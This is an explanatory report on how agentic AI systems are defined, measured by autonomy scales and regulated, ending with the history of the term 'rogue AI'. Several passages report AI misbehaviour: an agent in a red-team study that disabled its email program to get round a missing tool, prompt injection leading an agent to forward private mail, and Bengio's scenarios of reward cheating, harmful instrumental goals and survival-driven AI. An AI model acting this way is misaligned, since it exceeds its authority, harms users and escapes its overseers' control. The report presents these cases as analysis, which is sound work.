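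A chat model only supplies information, so if it invents a Friday flight, the passenger wastes a few minutes looking for it on the airline's website. Once a system has tools and credentials, its errors can take effect before anyone can catch them. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, writes that such failures "no longer merely misinform; they produce effects", and gives the examples of an agent selling off a portfolio or erasing a computer's files.

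Developers can limit a system's authority with instructions in the prompt or, much more strongly, with controls in the harness. Writing "ask before spending money" in the prompt makes the model more likely to ask. Programming the harness to hold every change_booking call until the passenger clicks "approve" works whatever the model outputs. Codex's prompt includes instructions on when the model should request permission, and Codex also runs commands in a sandbox. But Bolin notes that this sandbox covers only Codex's own tool for running commands. Tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

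### The same model in either design

A developer can use the same model in a plain chat window and in a harness, but only the model in the harness can change a flight booking. A harness can also run different models. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) reports that the Codex harness works with any model served through a compatible interface. "Agentic" therefore describes the whole system. Anthropic says that when it tests "an agent", it is testing the harness and the model together.

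Changing the harness or the tools can also change how well the system works. While preparing an agent for a programming benchmark, Anthropic found that the model made mistakes with a tool that took relative file paths, which depend on the folder the agent is working in. The engineers stopped the mistakes by making the tool require full paths, without changing the model.

Some of what makes an agentic system work is learned in training and stored in the model's weights. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* explains that during training a harness can run many loops in parallel, and developers use the results to update the model. Anthropic says that it optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with particular tool formats, and that Claude uses those tools more reliably than custom tools for the same job and recovers from errors better with them.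 Two models that are equally good at conversation may therefore perform very differently on a long task.

Training also affects when a system stops to ask questions. Anthropic puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces pausing over guessing. It reports that Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. The company offers this as a sign that the training works, but it gives no comparison with a model without that training, and harder tasks might prompt more questions from a model whether or not it had the training.

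A company that calls a model "agentic" may mean that it trained the model for long tasks with tools. That use of the word is reasonable, as long as readers know that the model still needs a harness to do anything. Ferreira argues that even a system with a model, memory, tools and planning is not an agent unless those parts keep its behaviour directed and within limits. This standard is demanding, and he offers no experiments to support it, but he is right that readers can learn little about how a system behaves from a list of its components.

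### How OpenAI and Anthropic define an agent

OpenAI's *Building agents*, a course for developers, gives what it calls a simple definition. An agent has instructions, guardrails and access to tools "to take action on the user's behalf". A system that only answers questions, like a chatbot, doesn't really qualify. OpenAI's longer guide is a little stricter. It defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" and excludes applications whose model does not control how the work proceeds.

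Anthropic defines an agent as a model that "directs its own processes and tool use when accomplishing a task". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares this definition with OpenAI's to show that even leading developers emphasise different properties. Anthropic emphasises who controls the process, while OpenAI emphasises acting for someone, which is the narrower of the two everyday meanings of "agent" that Franklin and Graesser noted in 1996.

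Definitions of an agent differ on fixed workflows. Suppose a programmer has written the steps of the flight change in advance: find the booking, look for the flight nearest the same time on the next day, and switch if the fee is under £50. The model only turns the passenger's sentence into dates. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* would call this a workflow, because the code sets the path. It reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs the process, but calls both "agentic systems". The workflow seems to fit OpenAI's simple definition of an agent, since it has instructions, limits and tools, and acts for the passenger, but OpenAI's longer guide would probably exclude it.

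Anthropic's distinction between workflows and agents helps people judge how far they can predict a system's steps. Anyone who reads the workflow's code can see that it will never cancel the return flight. The distinction doesn't separate safe systems from dangerous ones, since the workflow charges the passenger's card without asking. It is also not perfectly sharp. In one pattern that Anthropic classes as a workflow, no subtasks are fixed beforehand, so a central model decides quite a lot as it divides up the task and assigns the parts to other models.

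OpenAI's examples of agents are looser than its definitions. The longer guide includes a "weather agent" whose only tool looks up the weather. To show how to start an agent, it uses a question about the capital of the USA, which a model can answer without tools, so the loop would end after one round. OpenAI also defines an agent as "always operating within clearly defined guardrails". Read literally, this means a system that broke through its guardrails would no longer be an agent, and "rogue agent" would be a contradiction. OpenAI presumably included the phrase as advice to developers.

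### Why the number of steps matters

If each step of a task succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent of one another, then all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99 per cent reliability and 100 steps, this gives:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366

A system that gets 99 per cent of its steps right has about a 37 per cent chance of completing a hundred-step task without an error. The chance falls below 50 per cent at 69 steps, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. The same system would complete a five-step task like the flight change without an error about 95 per cent of the time.

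| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) turns the formula around to ask how long a task a model can manage. For a success rate s, the number of steps is:

H = ln s / ln p

If a system gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 per cent, it has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps. An improvement that looks trivial on a test of single steps therefore makes tasks about ten times as long feasible.

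The formula assumes that the system never repairs an error. If a system immediately notices and fixes a share r of its mistakes, the failure rate per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). At 99 per cent reliability per step, repairing half of the errors raises the chance of completing 100 steps from 37 to about 61 per cent, and repairing nine-tenths raises it to about 90 per cent. Programming suits agents partly because a failed test shows that something is wrong while there is still time to fix it.

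The evidence suggests that agents are often poor at noticing their own errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 2,518 recorded runs in which agents rarely caught their own mistakes and often failed to recover from the first one. It also describes an experiment in which a model's accuracy fell after researchers inserted false earlier outputs into its history. An error can therefore make the next one more likely, which the simple formula ignores. The recorded runs call for some caution, since a hard task might cause both the first mistake and the failure to recover. *ReflectPO* (2026) cites another benchmark in which agents recognised errors from outside better than they detected and recovered from their own, and it proposes training agents to handle their own errors.

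Another remedy is to return the agent to an earlier point after a mistake. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this by saving matching copies of the agent's context and its working environment. The agent goes back with information about what it tried, which raised success rates in the paper's tests. The method works in an environment that the developers control, where a folder of files can be restored, but it can't recover a seat that another passenger has since bought.

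The formula also treats all steps as equally difficult, but *LEAD* (2026) finds that errors in long puzzles are concentrated on a few hard steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows how far error correction can go when a task divides neatly, which most office work doesn't. Its method splits the work into the smallest possible steps, gives them to separate agents and corrects errors along the way.

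Researchers have tried to find out how an agent's failure rate changes during a task. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a person would need for the task. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. In 2026 Ord concluded instead that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), the data behind both views cannot show which is right, because they mix easy and hard tasks. Runs that go a long time without failing are mostly on easy tasks, so the average failure rate would fall even if it stayed constant within every task. Researchers would need to run the same tasks repeatedly to tell the difference.

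For now, *The Horizon Gap* assumes that errors are independent, which it treats as a useful starting point but not as established. The evidence it reviews suggests that long runs either go fine or go badly off course, with no reliable way to predict which. For someone who delegates a task, this is in some ways worse than a steady decline, because a good record on earlier runs gives little warning of failure. The 37 per cent figure is best read as a reason to check long tasks along the way, not as a prediction of how often a particular product will fail.

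### Borderline systems

A chatbot with web search already runs an agent loop. With Anthropic's search tool, the model can run several searches for one question, reading the results and deciding whether to search again. This is at least close to an agent by Anthropic's definition, but by OpenAI's it is still a system that answers questions. It is reasonable to call its mechanism agentic while noting that it has hardly any authority. The amount of authority matters when a web page contains hidden instructions meant to mislead the model, an attack known as prompt injection. The attack may spoil an answer if the chatbot can only search, but if it can also send email, the attacker may get it to forward private messages.

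A coding assistant that asks before each command is an agentic system with little autonomy. The model chooses the steps, and the user can veto any of them. How much this protects the user depends on whether they read the requests. A user who approves everything unread gives the system nearly full autonomy without changing any settings. Anthropic acknowledges that people sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts, and its programming product offers a mode in which the user reviews the whole plan at the start instead.

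A script might run every night, send each of the day's customer emails to a model once, and delete those that the model labels as spam. It deletes real emails with nobody watching, but it is ordinary automation rather than an agentic system because the model chooses no steps. The model only supplies a label, and the programmer decided in advance what follows from each label. OpenAI's longer guide explicitly excludes systems that use a model only for a single response or to classify text, and Anthropic's definition excludes the script too. The script can still do harm, for example by deleting a customer's order. Running on a timer doesn't disqualify it, because most agents also wait for an outside trigger, as Ferreira observes, whether a request, an event or a schedule.

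The hardest case is a chatbot that persuades someone to act. A chatbot with no tools might convince a user to move their savings into a worthless investment, which could do more harm than anything in the flight example. It still wouldn't be agentic under either company's definition, because it has no access to the bank and the transfer is made by the user, who could have refused or asked a friend first.

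The distinction between a chat model and an agentic system weakens as the person using the chat model thinks less about what it suggests. Some people copy a command from a chat window, run it on their computer without understanding it, paste the result back and wait for the next command. They are doing by hand what a harness does automatically. The model in effect decides the next step, and the person supplies the tools and the authority. The remaining difference is that the person might stop and ask what a command does. Calling a system "not agentic" therefore describes how it is put together and doesn't imply that it is harmless.

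### Chat products in 2026

Some chat products now let users choose between the two designs, and the same text box can take a question about relativity or an instruction to rearrange next week's meetings. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* presents "ChatGPT in agent mode" as an agent that customers can use without building anything. In Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, users choose which tools to switch on and set each action to run freely, wait for approval or stay blocked. Anthropic gives the example of someone who always lets Claude read their calendar but wants to approve each invitation before it goes out.

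Developers also combine the two designs out of users' view. OpenAI recommends that products with a conversational interface use GPT-5.6 Terra for the conversation and pass more demanding work to another model, GPT-6 Astra. The software kit described in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* lets programmers build the loop from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, into their own applications and set its tools, permissions and spending limits. A customer typing into a shop's help window may not know that such a loop is running.

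Whether a product works as a chat model or an agentic system depends more on how it is used than on which product it is. Readers can't tell from "ChatGPT" or "Claude" in a headline which tools were on or which actions the system could take without approval.

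## Scales and official definitions of agency

A coding agent that waits for approval before every command and one that works unattended overnight may use the same model in the same loop. Both are correctly called "agents", but the owner of the computer can't tell from that word what to expect. Many researchers therefore ask how agentic a system is instead of whether it is an agent. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* calls this property "agenticness". A system has more of it the better it can achieve difficult goals in complex environments, adapting along the way, with little supervision.

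### Why researchers moved to degrees

Yes-or-no definitions tend to include either nearly everything or nearly nothing. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) states that, in the most basic sense, "anything that does anything is an agent", and *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) notes that a thermostat qualifies under the traditional definition. OpenAI's paper uses HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as an example of the popular image of an AI agent. Nothing on sale in 2023 came close to HAL, so a definition strict enough to fit that image would have excluded the language models to which developers were gradually adding tools and other agent-like features. Yet the paper found "no clear line" separating agents from systems like GPT-4.

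The noun "agent" also has misleading associations. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, observe that people have long used it for chatbots and other software that merely resembles a human in conversation. They report that the recent literature increasingly prefers "agentic", as Andrew Ng did.

Degrees of agency are also useful to regulators. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) argues that without them, rules may hold very different systems to the same standard. A program that follows a fixed workflow would then face needless obstacles, or a system that acts independently would get too little oversight.

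### What the scales measure

Chan and colleagues list four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a person in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if it were built to achieve a particular measurable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which its decisions depend on one another, or its predictions extend far into the future.

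Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the references and writes the summary. A more agentic system does all of this when given only the topic. The user then no longer needs to choose the relevant papers and, they add, may no longer be able to.

OpenAI's paper also has four components:

- Goal complexity is how hard the goal would be for a person, and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. A system that answers analytical questions about both law and programming has more of it than one that only sorts texts into those two subjects.
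- Environmental complexity covers the conditions under which the system can succeed. A program that plays any board game expertly has more of it than a program that plays only chess.
- Adaptability is how well the system copes with the unexpected. Rule-based customer-service software has less of it than a human representative.
- Independent execution is how far the system can reliably achieve its goals with little human intervention. A car that drives itself under certain conditions has more of it than one that needs a driver throughout.

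The paper says that agenticness is distinct from the generality of a system's abilities, but this is hard to reconcile with counting the range of a system's goals as part of its agenticness. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel deal with this by making generality a separate property. After comparing seven definitions from computer science, they settled on autonomy, efficacy (roughly, the power to affect the world), goal complexity and generality. They use these properties to draw up "agentic profiles" of systems as different as a Waymo driverless car and AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A separate score for generality helps because a program can excel at Go without being able to do anything else.

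Kapoor and colleagues identified three clusters of factors that make people call a system more agentic, without proposing another definition. The first covers the environment and the goals, including whether the system must work out for itself how to pursue them. The second covers the user interface and supervision. A system is more agentic if it takes instructions in plain language and needs less watching. The third is system design, such as the use of tools or planning, or letting the model determine the order of steps. Design is an odd fit for the same scale because it describes how developers built the system, not what the system can do. By this standard, a chatbot becomes more agentic when it gains a search tool, even one it rarely uses.

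*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) has the longest of these lists, with five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (keeping track of the situation over time), learning and adaptation, and autonomy. Each dimension has a threshold, an intermediate and an advanced level. For autonomy, the threshold example is a trading program that halts when it meets a known type of error. The intermediate example is a drone that reroutes around obstacles during a site inspection, and the advanced example is a factory control system that devises a new production plan after an unprecedented set of breakdowns.

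In their 2026 compendium, Lassiter and Bent keep the five dimensions and sort existing tests under them. One measure of environmental interaction is the Tool Dexterity Index, which gives a system 1 point for the best use of a tool, −1 for misusing one and −0.5 for ignoring a better one:

TDI = sum of tool-use scores / number of opportunities to use tools

A system that chose well seven times out of ten, misused a tool twice and once overlooked a better one would score (7 − 2 − 0.5) / 10 = 0.45. This score is more precise than "intermediate", but it measures skill rather than danger, because a system loses one point whether it looks up the weather in the wrong town or deletes the wrong folder.

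### Levels of autonomy

Other researchers rate systems on a scale of a single property, autonomy. Such scales are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale by Sheridan and Verplank for remotely operated undersea equipment. The best-known scale to follow it is the one for driving automation from SAE, an engineering society, which runs from level 0, where the driver does everything, to level 5.

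*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to work without the user's involvement, and names each level after the role left to the user. Reuth Mirsky's scale in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) is closer to the scale used for cars. The two papers' scales use the same labels for different things.

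| Level | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Mirsky: the agent's autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | No such level | None; equivalent to hard-coding the task |
| L1 | Operator: directs the agent, which acts on command | Support |
| L2 | Collaborator: plans and works alongside the agent | Acts alone on well-defined sub-tasks |
| L3 | Consultant: gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | Full autonomy in some conditions; decides when to hand control back |
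| L4 | Approver: gives permission in specified risky situations | Full autonomy, which a person can override |
| L5 | Observer: can only monitor | Full autonomy in all conditions |

Feng and colleagues illustrate their levels with one request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release. The model, tools and computer are the same at every level. At L1 the user plans the work, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked. At L2 the agent drafts a plan that the user can edit, and they divide up the tasks. For example, the user might analyse the data while the agent does the reading. The user can take over the agent's tasks at any time. At L3 the agent does the work and consults the user about which literature to explore. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may not be able to take over.

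The example supports their main claim that autonomy is a design decision and doesn't follow automatically from ability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before each action, or let a mediocre one run unsupervised on simple jobs. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form and carry out an intention, using "intention" loosely enough that software can have one. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs calculations all day without supervision.

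They propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" that describe an agent's behavior for other developers. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* has adopted their five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

### Four systems on two scales

The table below rates four systems on OpenAI's four components and on the levels of Feng and colleagues. The customer-service bot is a language model that can look up orders and refund up to £50, and it passes larger claims to staff. The L4 and L5 placements marked with Feng and colleagues' names come from their paper. The other ratings are this report's estimates.

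| System | Goal complexity | Environmental complexity | Adaptability | Independent execution | Level of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat model | High | Low | Medium | Low | L1 at most |
| Customer-service bot | Low | Medium | Medium | High, for routine refunds | L3 or L4, depending on who counts as the user |
| Coding agent | High | High | Medium | Medium | L4 (Feng and colleagues, for SWE-agent and Devin) |
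| Long-running research agent | High | High | Medium | Low to medium | L5 (Feng and colleagues, for The AI Scientist) |

The research agent has the highest level of autonomy but a lower rating than the coding agent for independent execution. OpenAI's independent-execution component depends on what a system can *reliably* do alone, and a long research project has more chances to go wrong than a programming task with tests. The level of autonomy depends on how much the developer lets the system do alone. An unreliable agent that nobody supervises therefore gets a low rating for independent execution and a high level of autonomy. That combination is probably the most worrying, and identifying it requires both scales.

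Changing an agent's approval settings can also change its rating. If the coding agent's owner makes it ask before every command, it no longer belongs at L4, though it is just as capable as before. It doesn't clearly belong at a lower level either, because it still plans the work, as an L3 agent would, but can't act without permission, which is typical of L1. The levels are defined as if agents that do more of the planning also need less permission, which is often not true of commercial products.

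The bot has two possible levels, depending on who counts as the user. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, here the customer. The bot asks the customer for details and preferences, so it is at about L3. But the shop's staff approve the large refunds, and if they count as the user, the bot is at L4. A scale built around one user works less well when one person instructs the system and another supervises it.

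Published ratings conflict too. Wissuchek and Zschech give GitHub Copilot, which follows a programmer's work and suggests or changes code, as an example of an agentic system. Feng and colleagues use suggested code completions to illustrate L1, their lowest level, and say the "copilot" metaphor suits it. Both ratings can be right, since software that offers help unprompted is more agentic than a spreadsheet but still leaves the programmer in charge. On their own, though, the labels "agentic" and "L1" would lead buyers to expect rather different products.

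The disagreement is sharper over factory robots. Chan and colleagues write that many of them are highly autonomous but "do not have agency", because they stay within the factory and affect only the product they are making. Chan and colleagues give weight to open-ended effects that nobody specified. Bent says that a robotic arm that picks up parts from fixed locations has threshold agenticness, the lowest level on Bent's scale, which requires only a basic model of the surroundings and a fixed set of actions.

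Whether a plain chat model counts as agentic is also disputed. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, write that ChatGPT alone "would not be considered agentic", and cite OpenAI's paper for this. OpenAI's paper contrasts agentic systems with language models that answer questions, but also denies that there is a clear line. Flehmig and colleagues also plot ChatGPT on a chart of the same four components, where it has its own shape next to a program that analyses images.

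The most interesting difference between Feng's and Mirsky's scales is how they treat requests for help. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of agents misbehave. The agents ran around the clock, had unrestricted access to the command line of their own virtual machines, and could edit their own operating instructions. In one case, an agent with no tool for deleting an email disabled its whole email program instead. *Agents of Chaos*, which Mirsky co-wrote, places these agents only at L2 on her scale because they could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and hand it to their owner.

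An agent rises from L2 to L3 on Mirsky's scale by learning when to ask for help, but it moves up Feng's scale by asking less. The agents in the study would probably be low on Feng's scale too, since they tended to request detailed instructions even when told to act on their own. So "L2" can describe an agent that asks too often or one that doesn't ask when it should, and in either case a reader can't tell from the number that the agent can disable its own email program.

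### Bent's argument for stated criteria

Bent argues that "agent" has become too diluted to be useful unless writers state their criteria. She starts with two papers from the same prominent AI conference. In one, the "agents" are language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions. In the other, they learn by trial and error to play hide and seek. Agents are central to both papers' arguments, but a test designed for one kind would be of little use in assessing the other.

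She concludes from this that researchers can't easily compare or reproduce results, because each set of tests contains its maker's assumptions about what an agent is. She also concludes that the confusion spreads to people outside the field, who are less able than researchers to keep the meanings apart. She quotes competing definitions from Anthropic, the software company LangChain and the news site VentureBeat, and warns that lawmakers may rely on obsolete or incomplete ones.

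The evidence that ambiguous definitions harm the public is weaker than the evidence that they confuse researchers. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which people held mistaken ideas about what agents would do. Some were reluctant to type an instruction because they couldn't tell how far the agent would go with it, which the study calls "prompt gambling". Lassiter and Bent take this as a sign that ambiguous definitions affect trust. But even a perfect definition of "agent" might not remove that reluctance if the product's screen didn't show what the agent could do.

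Bent's remedy combines a minimum standard with her five dimensions. To count as an agent, a system must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep a representation of its situation between interactions. Simple chatbots do not meet this standard, but a language model with tools might, depending on how developers connect the tools and store the history. The standard also excludes an ordinary thermostat, which does not plan, but includes a robot vacuum cleaner, which finds its way around a room and returns to its charger.

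Her standard is clearer than most, though she doesn't apply it quite consistently. She excludes static expert systems, which apply fixed rules to questions in a specialist field, partly because they can't learn. But learning is not among her minimum requirements, and she says the vacuum cleaner can't improve with experience either. She also treats recommendation systems, such as those that choose the next video, as a boundary case. Chan and colleagues point out that a system trained only to predict people's interests may end up changing those interests, because that can also make its predictions come true. It would be strange to exclude such a system because it works by "statistical pattern matching", which is Bent's reason for excluding many recommenders.

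She disagrees with those who, like Ng, prefer a broad definition that excludes no one, because she thinks the present breadth hinders research more than it helps. She grants that five dimensions may oversimplify, but says that more can be added. Nobody can force a whole field to adopt new terms, so she offers the framework as a tool for people to use if they find it useful. Her most practical recommendation, which hardly depends on the framework, is that researchers say which aspects of agenticness they mean, and to what degree, and that test designers say which ones they measure.

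### No single ranking and no threshold

A scale with several dimensions doesn't always show which of two systems is more agentic. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, the plain chat model in the table scores (3, 1, 2, 1) on OpenAI's four components, and the customer-service bot scores (1, 2, 2, 3). One system is clearly more agentic than another if it scores at least as high on every component and higher on at least one. The chat model scores higher on goals, and the bot scores higher on environment and independent execution, so neither is clearly more agentic.

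Adding up the scores would force a ranking:

A = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

Each x is the score on one component, and each w is that component's weight. With equal weights of 1, the bot scores 8 and the chat model 7. If goal complexity counts double, the chat model scores 10 and the bot 9. The scale doesn't set the weights, so the ranking depends on who picks them. Even the component scores are unreliable, because the step from low to medium may not be as large as the step from medium to high.

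Bent's own examples are a robot vacuum cleaner, a personal assistant, a set of simulated townspeople and an imaginary research system. They don't show this problem because each rates at least as high as the one before it on every dimension. Real products may not line up this way.

For a law, the lack of a threshold is a bigger problem than the lack of a ranking. A rule that applied only to systems high on every component would miss the customer-service bot, which spends the shop's money, but a rule that applied to systems high on any one component would catch the plain chat model. Writers on the subject often leave the threshold vague. In *AI Agents and Agentic AI*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2025) agree with OpenAI that agenticness is a gradual spectrum. They also write that agents become "Agentic AI" once their capabilities reach a "sufficiently high threshold", but give no figure or test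 for it.

Defenders of these scales can reply that they were not meant to rank systems. OpenAI's paper treats agenticness as a property rather than a category, and separate scores for each component can suggest which precautions a system needs, which a total can't. Flehmig and colleagues use the components to ask which matter most for reliability once a system is running, a question they could not have asked with a single score. They conclude that environmental complexity and adaptability matter most, because no test before release can cover everything the system will meet. They set goal complexity aside as something for developers to deal with before release. Their conclusion relies on the assumption that all earlier testing went perfectly, which they admit is impossible in practice.

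Regulators can still set a threshold by choosing a single property and accepting what it leaves out. The levels for cars work fairly well because every car has the same task, and the main uncertainty is who has to watch the road. General-purpose agents have no common task, so an autonomy level has to come with a description of what the agent is doing and what it can access.

### What official texts say

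The European Union's AI Act regulates "AI systems" and has no separate definition of an agent. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", among other criteria, but doesn't list the levels. The definition covers both a plain chat model and an agent that runs for days. It excludes software that only follows rules written by people, which avoids the thermostat problem. The Act's obligations depend largely on what a system is for. Software that ranks job applicants can count as high-risk even if it only makes recommendations, while a coding agent with access to a whole computer is not high-risk for that reason alone.

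The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the same phrase about varying levels of autonomy in its AI Risk Management Framework. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel group the framework with the AI Act because both match safeguards to a system's overall risk. They argue that both need to address more fully what is new about agents. According to Flehmig and colleagues, ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from two international standards bodies, doesn't mention agentic AI by name but does address highly autonomous systems. It suggests that current methods probably can't reduce the reliability risks of such systems far enough.

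Two other documents focus on whether a person can intervene. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats agents as a heightened risk because people have less opportunity to intervene before a failure does harm. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a public register of agentic systems, traces their special risks to the four characteristics from Chan and colleagues. It stresses that these systems can do harm directly, for example by hacking a website. This emphasis suits a register of agents, but it draws attention away from the harm that persuasive chatbots can do.

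Singapore's government published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The voluntary framework advises organisations to restrict an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and to decide in advance which steps need a person's approval. A company can follow this advice without knowing where its system falls on any scale of agency. The advice is less useful for systems that influence people only through their messages to them.

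NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Shapira and colleagues report that its priorities are agent identity, authorisation and security. These concern who an agent is acting for and what it is allowed to do, and most of the research scales cover neither. One exception is "agentiality", the advocate Richard Whitt's term for the degree to which a system is "actually authorized to ably represent the end user". Bent cites the term as an example of the confusion, but the distinction it draws is useful. Two coding agents may have identical profiles and both run at L4, although one has permission to delete a customer database and the other has the password but not the permission.

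## What "rogue AI" means and where the term comes from

Many people would say that a coding agent had gone rogue if it deleted a customer database that it could access but had no permission to delete. Some researchers reserve the term for a system that could kill a large part of humanity. Other people use it for chatbots that were merely rude. The word "rogue" is far older than computers.

### Beggars, elephants and traders

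In the sixteenth century, "rogue" was thieves' slang. Quinion writes in *Rogue* that it meant an idle vagrant and seems to come from "roger", a beggar who pretended to be a poor student. Merriam-Webster's *Rogue* entry dates the noun a century earlier, so its exact start is uncertain. The meaning soon widened to dishonest people in general. The Dictionary of the Older Scottish Tongue's *Roge, Rogue* (1990) quotes a 1610 criminal trial that grouped "rooges" with thieves and "sea-robberis".

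The elephant sense of "rogue" is on record only from the nineteenth century, so Quinion rejects the popular story that the word first meant an elephant expelled from its herd. Europeans in Ceylon used it for a male elephant that lived apart from any herd, which an old glossary entry in Bibliomania's *ROCK-PIGEON to ROHILLA* describes as "usually a bold marauder, and a danger to travellers". This sense did shape the modern adjective, which Merriam-Webster explains as resembling such an elephant in being "isolated, dangerous, or uncontrollable".

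Peter Baring, the chairman of Barings Bank, called Nick Leeson a rogue trader after Leeson's hidden losses in Singapore ruined the bank in 1995. Baring was thinking of a rogue elephant. The Independent's *Rogue* noted that he meant someone apart from the herd, and added drily that nobody was suggesting the other elephants behaved like that. Leeson had gone far beyond his authority to trade, but the bank had also let him run the office that recorded his trades, which made the losses easy to hide. Calling him a rogue was accurate, but it also drew attention away from the people who should have supervised him.

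In the 1990s American officials began to use the term "rogue states" for countries such as Iraq and North Korea, which they accused of breaking international rules. No one is in charge of states the way a bank is in charge of its traders, so anyone who calls a state "rogue" is also making a claim about who sets the rules.

The elephant, the trader and the state each belonged to some kind of order, left it and became dangerous to others. Being dangerous isn't enough to make something rogue. A tiger that attacks a traveller is as dangerous as the elephant, but it isn't rogue, because tigers live alone and it has no group to leave. Likewise, a military drone that kills exactly the people its operators targeted is dangerous but not rogue.

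### Machines in fiction

The idea of machines turning on people came from fiction. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), robot slaves revolt against their human masters. Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence in fiction* lists the play among the earliest stories of AI rebellion and describes the usual plot as machines becoming self-aware, rejecting human authority and trying to destroy humanity. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 kills most of its ship's crew.

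The AI in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) is closer to what engineers now mean by "rogue". *VURT YOUR ENTHUSIASM (22)* (Vaca, 2024) describes the hero as stealing data for an AI that wants to break free of its restraining programming. The AI is looking for a way around specific limits, and it doesn't need to hate anyone to do so.

It is unclear who first used "rogue AI" or "rogue computer" in print. The earliest example of "artificial intelligence" in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction is from Frank Herbert's *Dune Messiah* (1969), and a 2006 story still uses the phrase "renegade artificial intelligences". Writers evidently used the character long before they settled on a name for it.

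The machines in these stories usually know what they are doing and want to rebel. Researchers adopted the term but don't require either trait for an AI to count as rogue.

### Bengio's definition

In May 2023, Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* defined a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could behave in ways "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans". Because of the word "could", a system can qualify even if it never harms anyone. It also doesn't have to break a rule. If a mass murderer built a system to kill people, it would be rogue by this definition even if it obeyed him perfectly. In that respect, Bengio's use of "rogue" is very different from its use in "rogue elephant".

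He argues in steps that such a system is possible:

1. Human brains are biological machines, so a machine could be as intelligent as a person.
2. A computer that learned as well as a person would go on to surpass people, because it could copy itself onto many machines, pool what the copies learned and read the whole internet fairly quickly.
3. Developers already know how to train systems to pursue goals. Someone could therefore build a superintelligent system that sets goals of its own, perhaps as steps towards goals that people gave it.
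4. Unless its goals guaranteed that it would avoid harming humanity, such a system could do catastrophic harm, which makes it potentially rogue.
5. So someone could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as the principles of superintelligence are known.

Bengio admits that the fourth step basically follows from his definitions. In his example, people ask an AI to fix climate change, and it designs a virus that kills much of humanity, because people are the main obstacle and nobody had made clear enough what counted as harm. He considers the objection that such harm isn't inevitable, since researchers might learn to align these systems. He replies that they haven't yet, and that the gap in power between the AI and humans could turn a slight misalignment into a large harm. This is a good argument that rogue AI is possible, but it includes no estimate of the probability, which is what researchers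 mostly disagree about.

He then describes several ways in which a rogue AI might arise. In the simplest, one person who wants to kill as many people as possible could build it from a published recipe. A system might also go rogue without anyone intending harm, by pursuing a harmless goal through a harmful intermediate one, such as turning most of the planet into computing equipment so that it can calculate better. Or it might find a way to cheat its own reward and then do anything to keep the reward coming. This is called wireheading, after experiments in which animals pressed a lever for pleasurable electrical stimulation until they starved. Finally, competition between companies or armies might favour more autonomous systems until survival became their main goal.

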